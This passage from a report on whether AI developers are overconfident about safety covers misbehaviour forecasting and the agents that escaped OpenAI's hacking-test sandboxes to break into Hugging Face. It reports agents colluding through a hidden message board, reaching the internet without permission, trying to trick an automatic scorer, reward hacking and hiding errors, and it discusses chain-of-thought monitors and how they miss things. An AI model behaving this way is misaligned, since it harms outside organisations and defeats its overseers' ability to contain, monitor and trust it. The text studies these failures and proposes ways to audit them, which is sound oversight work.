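For misbehavior such as deception, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only while the written reasoning reveals the model's intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it also reported that misbehavior was harder to detect from Astra's reasoning and actions than from Sol's. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from poorer detection.

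To check the grader, a developer could have people read a random sample of the replies it passed. Outsiders could do this more credibly, since OpenAI currently makes the forecasts, runs the grader and publishes the score. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first step. Under the agreement, announced in November 2026, staff of the research group Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well its internal alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception.

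OpenAI has kept using the method. It again estimated rates of disallowed content from representative conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as a current method.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders without access to private ChatGPT conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newer models. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

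In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and tracked 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. An outsider can therefore tell whether a failure happens about once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000, but would usually miss a bias as small as the one in OpenAI's own forecasts.

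Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The age of the conversations seems to matter more. Most are short exchanges without tools, and Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average.

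Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two methods gave almost identical rankings (correlation 0.97). But the judge was an OpenAI model, and neither ranking was checked against real rates at the other companies. Outsiders can forecast misbehaviour from public data, but they need the developer's own count to check how accurate the forecast was.

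### Extrapolating to rarer behavior

A replay can only measure behavior that appears in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to show up in a test. The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so that the same query can produce many safe replies and then a harmful one. The chance that a query produces the harmful behavior is its elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by sampling many replies or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.

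The method measures p for each test query and extrapolates how large the highest values will become when there are many more queries. It first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

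−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, solve for Q(n) at a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, reaching 4.1 at one query in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could easily have produced no harmful reply, yet among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that produces a harmful reply about once in every 60 attempts.

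Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of n queries receives one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

With a million queries, each with a probability of 1 in a million, that chance is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. The extreme-value forecasts were therefore more often too high than too low, the opposite of OpenAI's simulation.

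The accuracy depends on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. A language model wrote the test queries, and the "deployment" was a larger batch of the same kind. Real attackers change their approach when an attack fails, and users find new uses for a new model. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under these changes. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

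### Why a good score may not carry over to catastrophes

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Finding no cases in 700,000 real conversations would establish only that the rate is below about 1 in 230,000, by the 3/T bound. At a billion queries a day, that would still allow more than 4,000 cases daily.

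Forecasts that are well calibrated on frequent, mild failures may be less well calibrated on rare, severe ones. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are slight evidence of this. On average, the five behaviors forecast at more than 50 per 100,000 replies were 1.2 times as common as predicted, while the six forecast at fewer than 10 were 2.2 times as common. Most of that difference comes from calculator hacking, without which the second figure is 1.4.

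The larger problem is that severe failures may have different causes from minor ones, as the explosion at Texas City had different causes from everyday injuries. Inventing a fact in a chat requires different abilities and opportunities from breaking into a computer system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were working in a security evaluation, which no sample of ChatGPT conversations would have represented.

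Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious misbehavior is likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. If 1% of conversations produced all the severe failures of some kind, replaying only those would find 100 times as many failures for the same effort, and the developer would divide the resulting rate by 100. The correction fails if severe failures also come from conversations the developer considered harmless and did not replay. A new model may also fail in situations that no past conversation contains, for example when it has a tool that earlier models lacked.

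## What incidents, staff and outside reviews show about AI developers

Evidence about failures that such forecasts miss comes from incident reports, from staff and from outside reviewers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit flaws in software. It ran many copies of each model, called agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. An agent passed a task by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have had no solution.

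Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. It was the most severe incident of its kind that OpenAI has found. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

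OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. The table draws on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July 5 incident do not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
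| July 5 | Responders find that an internal service has been compromised at administrator level | They block the known route, rebuild the service and resume testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| July 19 | Another alert reports unusual activity | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, and connects them to the break-in the next day |

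Agents regained internet access on July 8, a day after testing resumed.

### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI relied heavily on the sandbox, which it says it had tested and validated. It switched off the safeguards that protect its customers to measure what the models could do without them. It also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, which it used on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

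The missing monitoring is better evidence of what OpenAI believed than anything it wrote afterward, because OpenAI made that choice before anyone knew the outcome. A company that expected its agents to escape would probably have monitored them. But OpenAI may have meant to extend the monitoring and not yet done so, or judged that the extra safety was not worth the delay.

Two employees had raised this problem months earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes emails in which they told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded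 that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

The executives' reply is about the schedule, so it does not show how dangerous they thought the tests were. They may have thought the worry was unfounded, which would be overconfidence, or thought it was reasonable and accepted the risk to meet a deadline.

Hindsight also makes the emails look more significant than they may be. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and one in 1,000 complains each year about how it monitors tests. It would receive five complaints a year on average, with a 96% chance of at least two, even if the monitoring were excellent. The emails deserve more weight than a general complaint because they identified the safeguard that was later missing. But a fair assessment would also consider the other warnings executives received in those months, including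 those that proved mistaken.

The decision on June 27 is easier to judge. By then the responders knew that agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to move through the network, which was direct evidence that the isolation had failed. They still advised letting the test continue, possibly because suspicious activity looks normal in a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, faults the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the responders thought the danger was small or misunderstood what they were seeing.

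The leaders who responded on July 5 made a different mistake. They took the compromise seriously and repaired the weakness they knew about, but did not know about the message board. Like NASA's top managers before Challenger, they were confident partly because information had not reached them.

OpenAI has since accepted some of the blame. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have".

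There is good evidence that OpenAI overrated its ability to contain these agents. It restarted the tests after a serious compromise, and the repair failed within about a day. The size of the error is unknown. To calculate K, the ratio of the realized rate to the predicted one, an outsider would need a written estimate, made by someone at OpenAI before July, of the chance of escape.

OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This claim also calls for caution, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior. Like NASA's later Shuttle risk models, the monitor was checked against events its designers already knew about. A better test would use misbehavior they had never seen.

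OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents, rather than 700, would still have joined the attack. Seven might have achieved much less, because the agents built on one another's discoveries, but it took only one agent to start the main message board.

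### What the outside investigation covered

The METR and Redwood investigation cannot by itself establish that OpenAI was overconfident. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, after the warnings in May and June.

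The investigators therefore provide strong evidence of what the agents did but almost none of what OpenAI's staff believed. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the investigation's limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published report, although the investigators say it lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

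The counts of agents are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the agents reading the transcripts included one that had taken part in the hack. The investigators do not believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm that.

### Similar incidents and a lawsuit

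Like OpenAI, other developers misjudged their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes Anthropic's case in terms similar to OpenAI's. During tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's models reached the public internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

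If several companies trusted similar sandboxes for similar reasons, comparing the companies would not reveal the mistake. The Hugging Face attack gave every developer a reason to search its old records, and some of these incidents might otherwise have stayed unnoticed. The cluster of disclosures therefore does not show that such incidents became more common.

Anthropic's disclosures show that its containment failed, but a failure doesn't prove overconfidence, because a company may have understood and accepted the risk. To show overconfidence, an investigator would need to know what warnings Anthropic had, who received them and what those people expected.

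In November 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That claim invites hindsight bias. Even if a court agrees with it, a finding about what OpenAI should have expected would not show what the company actually expected.

### What staff have said

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

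Both are evidence of serious concern inside these companies, but neither is a survey. In a survey, researchers ask a known sample from a list of people the same question and count those who disagree or do not answer. A journalist's sources are people who were willing to talk, and a letter lists only those who agreed to sign. If the signatories' companies employ 20,000 people in total, about 5.5% of them signed, but the share who agree with the letter could be anywhere from 5.5% to 100% because nobody asked the rest. Some may disagree, while others may fear for their jobs or never have seen the letter.

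The letter also addresses a different question from overconfidence. An employee can think her own employer estimates its risks correctly and still want governments to help slow AI development, because she may believe that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

David Robinson left OpenAI in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture, including an optimistic assumption that problems will get sorted out. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI developers should operate like nuclear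 plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic at about the same time said that competition was overriding safety and that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, according to 新京报. This differs from Robinson's complaint about optimism, which describes overconfidence, because a company can gamble while knowing the odds. Both people had inside knowledge, but both had also decided to leave, so neither is typical of the staff who remain.

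No AI developer appears to have published a safety climate survey with a known sample and separate results for managers and other staff. Without one, nobody can calculate the gap index, which is the difference between the share of frontline staff and the share of senior managers who report problems. The emails at OpenAI show the usual disagreement, with employees more worried than executives, but they came from only two people.

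Leaders' statements weaken the case for a wide gap between executives and staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would also support a pause. If executives are as worried as their staff, the gap index should be close to zero.

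These statements commit the companies to little, however. According to the review, the proposed pause would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped together on identical, verifiable terms. An executive could support it without expecting it to happen, and could worry about the industry while trusting his own company's safeguards. People who share a worry can also estimate the risk inaccurately.

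### What the safety index measures

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and research on controlling advanced AI. They used the American scale, which runs from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
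| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The lowest marks were for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI did best there, with a D+.

A low grade is based on a company's published practice and survey answers, not on what the company believes. A developer with no published safety plan could privately have a realistic view of its danger, while one with an excellent plan could trust it too much. To detect overconfidence, the reviewers would need each company's own estimate of its risk, which the index does not collect. Its survey has 34 questions on topics such as whistleblowing policy, outside testing and safety teams, and each company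 gives a single official set of answers.

The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that did not, averaging 1.83 against 0.58. If answering had no connection with the scores, there would be only a 1 in 126 chance of all five outscoring the other four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but part of the link comes from the scoring method, because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators and a company that answers gives the reviewers evidence of good practices they might otherwise have missed.

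The index's reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. The index publishes average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how well the seven reviewers agreed, although they could do so for the coding procedure for accident investigations.

The reviewers' evidence ended on June 3, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the index offers a small test of whether its reviews can anticipate incidents. OpenAI led the risk assessment category, partly because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers, but its own testing then produced the attack. One case cannot show that the grades fail to predict incidents, especially since a company that tests more has more chances of an accident during testing. The index also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal models before using them widely inside the company.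 That advice was close to the actual weakness, though the attack happened during an evaluation rather than in everyday internal use.

The index also concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is a good reason not to treat the messages as evidence of what the leaders think. But dishonesty, or leaders knowingly accepting the risk, would explain the mismatch at least as well as overconfidence would.

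### Evidence of caution

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (凤凰网, 2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

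These decisions are the best evidence against overconfidence at OpenAI. Shelving a finished model costs a company revenue and lets rivals get ahead. The decisions also show that the tests can change what the company does, unlike the Shuttle's launch constraint, which was repeatedly waived.

But the decision is evidence of what OpenAI believed in September, after an attack had brought it investigations and worldwide attention, and does not show that the company was realistic in June.

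One shelved model is also weak evidence of how many unsafe models the tests miss. Estimating that would require models with known flaws, or a record of every model the company considered releasing and what happened to each. The 12 reports that Robinson oversaw can't supply this record, because a launch report normally exists only if the launch went ahead. They would leave out any model that the company stopped earlier.

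Both companies also publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic disclosed its own agents' intrusions and received the index's highest grade for sharing information. OpenAI released a detailed account of its missed warnings. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior under a new incident-reporting framework, including cases in which models hid errors.

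These disclosures are stronger evidence against dishonesty than against overconfidence, because a company can report every failure it finds and still underestimate the next one. But publishing them lets outsiders challenge the company's interpretation, which should make a large error harder to sustain. OpenAI has already revised one of its own interpretations. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

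Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. 杨, summarizing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's models account for the most incidents of concerning behavior, with more than a dozen attempts to break into organizations' systems and other unauthorized acts. This count is ambiguous in the same way as near-miss reports at refineries, because OpenAI may have had more incidents than its rivals or may have looked harder for them.

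### Whether AI developers have normalized deviance

Some of this record resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. The argument is that AI models cheat on tests so often, and with so little harm, that staff stop being alarmed by it.

OpenAI's report partly supports the argument. It describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models. It adds that shortcuts are sometimes desirable, which makes it hard to draw a line between acceptable shortcuts and cheating. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned rewards. Staff who saw cheating every week might well have assumed the message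 board was another routine case.

The decision on June 27 fits this account best, because responders saw agents break out of their intended isolation and let the test continue. The rest of the timeline fits less well. People can get used to an anomaly only if they know about it, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know about the message board. The period was also short, with eight weeks between the first message in May and the renewed internet access in July. The Shuttle, by comparison, flew for more than four years after engineers first found erosion in a booster seal. On July 5, responders opened a security incident rather than accept the compromise as normal, and they blocked the route they had found, although the repair was too narrow.

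Since the attack, OpenAI has tightened its limits, which is the opposite of normalization. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders of June 27 would have had to justify continuing instead of justifying a pause. Dismissing alerts as false without good evidence would be a clear sign of normalization.

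The companies' promises give the argument a stronger basis, but the changes to them look more like accepted risk than normalization. The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost". Some of the companies, however, tied their pledges to what their competitors do, not to a run of safe results. A company that relaxes a limit because its rivals have not adopted one may still fully understand the danger.

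Notes or messages that OpenAI's on-call staff wrote on June 27 could show whether they had grown used to agents breaking rules, misunderstood the alert, or felt pressure to keep the test running. Such documents may become public, because by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve its internal records.

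## How a measurement at an AI developer could be run

A researcher or auditor could learn more by recording people's beliefs before anyone knows the outcome than by relying on subpoenaed messages. Such messages may eventually show what OpenAI's staff believed in June 2026, but they would cover only a few decisions at one company, and only because those decisions went badly. The four-step design proposed below combines methods from other industries with OpenAI's method of forecasting misbehavior. No AI developer appears to have carried it out. The dates assume a first round in February 2027, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

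### Step 1: Record beliefs before outcomes

An outside body asks the same questions of leaders who can approve or stop a release, safety staff, and the engineers who train and run the models. Everyone answers alone, before any meeting on the subject, so that junior staff don't copy the chief executive's answers. On February 26 the outside body closes the file of answers and publishes its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an answer.

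These are five sample questions. An agent-hour is one AI agent running for one hour, and Step 3 defines the severity levels.

| Question | Period in 2027 | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents at level 2 or above will the company's agents cause per million agent-hours? | March 1 to August 31 | Outside judges count incidents from the logs and divide by the recorded agent-hours |
| Will an outside team defeat the sandbox that isolates hacking tests? | May 3 to May 28 | Yes if the team reads a marked file on a server outside the sandbox |
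| Of 50 planted episodes of agent misbehavior, how many will the company's monitoring flag within 30 minutes? | June 1 to June 30 | The auditor plants them at random times and checks the alert log |
| In how many of every 100,000 replies will the next major model present an invented fact as true? | First 30 days after release | A fixed grader marks a random sample, and people check some of the replies it passed; void if there is no release by August 31 |
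| Will an outsider tell the company about a level 3 incident before its own staff have recorded it? | March 1 to August 31 | Yes if the outsider's message predates the first internal record |

The last question is modeled on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI connected to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

In the incident question, people forecast a rate rather than a total because use of the models may grow. If engineers expected 4 million agent-hours and the company ran 12 million, their forecast of the total could be far too low even if they had judged the risk per hour correctly. To test for overprecision, people should also give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

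For the question about defeating a safeguard, the researcher should choose a safeguard the company says it relies on. Companies' safety policies are a good place to find one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all 12 policies published by then described measures against misuse of released models. Nine also set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection.

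Leaders also state how high the incident rate would have to be for them to stop. If they forecast the rate correctly and carry on, they have accepted the risk and are not overconfident.

A real study would need many more than five questions. Suppose leaders give each of 40 unwelcome events a 10% chance. They should expect four to happen. If their estimates are right and the events are independent, eight or more will happen only 4% of the time. With five such questions, two or more events would happen 8% of the time, although two out of five looks like a worse miss than eight out of 40.

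### Step 2: Survey staff through an outside body

A survey covers matters that forecasts leave out, such as whether people feel able to stop work. Staff could mark how far they agree with statements like these:

- I could pause a training run or a test tomorrow without harming my career.
- When a monitor raises an alert, we find the cause before we carry on.
- The release date decides how much testing a model gets.
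- I know which test results would stop our next release.
- I have seen a model do something worrying that nobody reported.

None of them contains the word "safety", because managers at the Norwegian rail administration gave higher marks to questions that did.

The outside body sends each person a single-use link, keeps the individual answers and gives the company only group totals. In a small safety team, even a total can expose people. If everyone gives the same answer, a manager who sees the total knows what each of them said. For a group of n people who each have a probability p of giving a problematic answer, the chance of this is

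pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

A coin flip can protect people further. Each person flips a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails, so nobody can tell from a "yes" what that person's true answer is. If y is the share who say "yes", then 2y − 1 estimates the share whose true answer is "yes". Doubling y also magnifies its random error.

The table assumes that 30% of people have a problem to report. The 95% margins of error are approximate and are calculated as if the answers were a sample of what the group would say over time.

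| Group | People | Chance that all answer alike | Margin when asked directly | Margin with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers on one safety team | 3 | 37% | ±52 points | over ±100 points |
| One whole safety team | 12 | 1.4% | ±26 points | ±54 points |
| Safety teams at six companies | 72 | almost zero | ±11 points | ±22 points |
| Engineers at one company | 400 | almost zero | ±4 points | ±9 points |

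The coin method works for the engineers but makes the survey of a single safety team nearly useless. If the team's 12 members are asked directly, they are unlikely to all agree, which would reveal each person's answer, but the result could not distinguish a team where one person in ten has a problem from one where half do. Pooling the safety teams of six companies narrows the margin of error, but the pooled result can't be used to assess any one team.

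The outside body should therefore not report on any group smaller than about ten, which rules out splitting a safety team by seniority or length of service. It should also avoid frequent reports on the same small team, because if one member leaves and complaints drop from four to three, the others can guess who complained. For a team this small, confidential interviews would probably be more informative than percentages.

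### Step 3: Define incidents and exposure

Everyone has to agree on what counts as an incident before the forecasts begin, which can be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

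A study could use four levels:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent acts against its instructions, with effects only on its own task | It fabricates a test result |
| 2 | An agent gains access that nobody gave it or hides its actions, without entering an outsider's systems | It reaches the internet from a sandbox |
| 3 | An agent enters or damages an outsider's systems, or takes administrator control of the company's own | The attack on Hugging Face |
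| 4 | Someone dies or is seriously hurt, damage exceeds $100 million, or the company cannot stop the agent within a day | An agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies |

Levels 1 and 2 would supply most of the data. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Judges should also record the level each incident would probably have reached if one more safeguard had failed. Otherwise a catastrophe averted by luck would count the same as a trivial breach.

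The study also needs a rule for grouping events into incidents. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and, according to The Decoder's account of Hugging Face's analysis, roughly 17,600 automated actions. It should count as one incident, because the Poisson test assumes independent events and the agents shared their discoveries. The judges can record the number of agents separately as a measure of the incident's size.

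The right unit of exposure depends on the failure. Conversations suit failures in chat, such as invented facts. Agent-hours suit failures in which a model acts. But an hour in a hacking test with the safeguards off is much more dangerous than an hour of routine coding, so the study should count them separately. A faster model does more in an hour, so the company should also log the number of actions. Training runs are the natural unit for misbehavior that training rewards, but a company carries out few large ones. After ten runs without an incident, a true rate of one incident in four runs would still be plausible.

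An incident rate pooled across models is hard to interpret when the models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and was reporting on GPT-6 Astra by September. Suppose a company's older model causes two incidents in eight million agent-hours and its newer one causes six in two million. The pooled rate is 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours, but the newer model's rate is 3. If the newer model does all the work in the next half-year, another ten million agent-hours, a forecast based on the pooled rate would be eight incidents, while one based on the newer model's rate would be 30.

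Splitting the data by model corrects this but leaves few incidents for each model. The newer model had six, so the 95% confidence interval for its incident rate runs from 1.1 to 6.5 per million agent-hours. The best compromise is to ask for a separate forecast for each model and test the forecasts together, as one would for reactors with different predicted rates.

### Step 4: Score the results

The outside body calculates the signed forecast error for each group of staff, the gap index from the survey, and the share of safety reviews that changed a decision. If some kinds of incident never occur, the logarithm in the signed error is undefined, so the outside body should instead divide the total number of incidents that occurred by the total number forecast.

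Here are four possible results. A ratio of 3 means three times as many incidents as the group forecast.

| Company | Leaders' ratio | Safety staff's ratio | Gap index | Reviews that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.1 | 18 points | 2% |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1 point | 2% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 18 points | 3% |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 points | 12% |

Company A shows the clearest pattern of overconfidence. Its leaders expected far too few incidents, its safety staff judged the rate about right, and reviews seldom changed what the company did. At Company B, everyone made the same mistake, so the survey shows no disagreement. Leaders at Companies C and D forecast accurately, which is evidence against overconfidence. C's safety staff were too pessimistic, and its reviews may change little because few of its models have serious problems.

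A single index would hide these differences. Suppose a regulator gives one point for a leaders' ratio above 2, one for a gap above ten points and one for a review share below 5%. B and C would both score two, although B's leaders badly underestimate the danger and C's do not. The regulator should judge overconfidence by the leaders' forecast error and use the other measures to help explain the result.

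One round of forecasts will rarely be enough to show whether leaders are overconfident. If they forecast ten incidents and the true rate is double that, the Poisson test at the 5% level will detect the underestimate 84% of the time. If they forecast three, it will detect a doubling only 39% of the time. Larger counts make underestimates easier to detect, which is another reason to count level 2 incidents rather than wait for level 4 incidents.

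The scorer should also compare the sealed forecasts with the company's public statements from the same months. If leaders privately expected ten incidents while the company called its controls airtight, the problem is dishonesty.

### Gaming and the limits of culture programs

Forecasters can game the signed error once bonuses or licenses depend on it. For example, a leader can avoid looking overconfident by predicting 100 incidents. Rewards should therefore depend on accuracy, and the direction of the error should be reported but not rewarded. One suitable measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 for saying so and 0.25 for saying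 50%.

Companies can also change the definitions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank's risk staff then changed core assumptions in the model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. In this design, the definitions stay fixed for each round, and outside judges classify the incidents.

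Kroll and colleagues raise a deeper objection to such programs, warning that "a safety culture is not an instrument to be deployed". They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system to install. In their view, culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and it affects which safety actions people see as legitimate but does not itself produce them. They are also wary of official critics. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic.

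A company could easily complete a survey and a forecasting exercise every six months and cite them as proof of a healthy culture. The measurements would then become another source of false assurance. They can show whether people expected too few incidents, but they do not make anyone act on the results. Kroll and colleagues think it matters whether an organization has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Before the first round, the board should therefore write down what it will do if, for example, the outside team defeats the sandbox. If the board debates the matter from scratch after the team succeeds, the exercise has not changed how the company makes decisions.

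### Lawsuits and access

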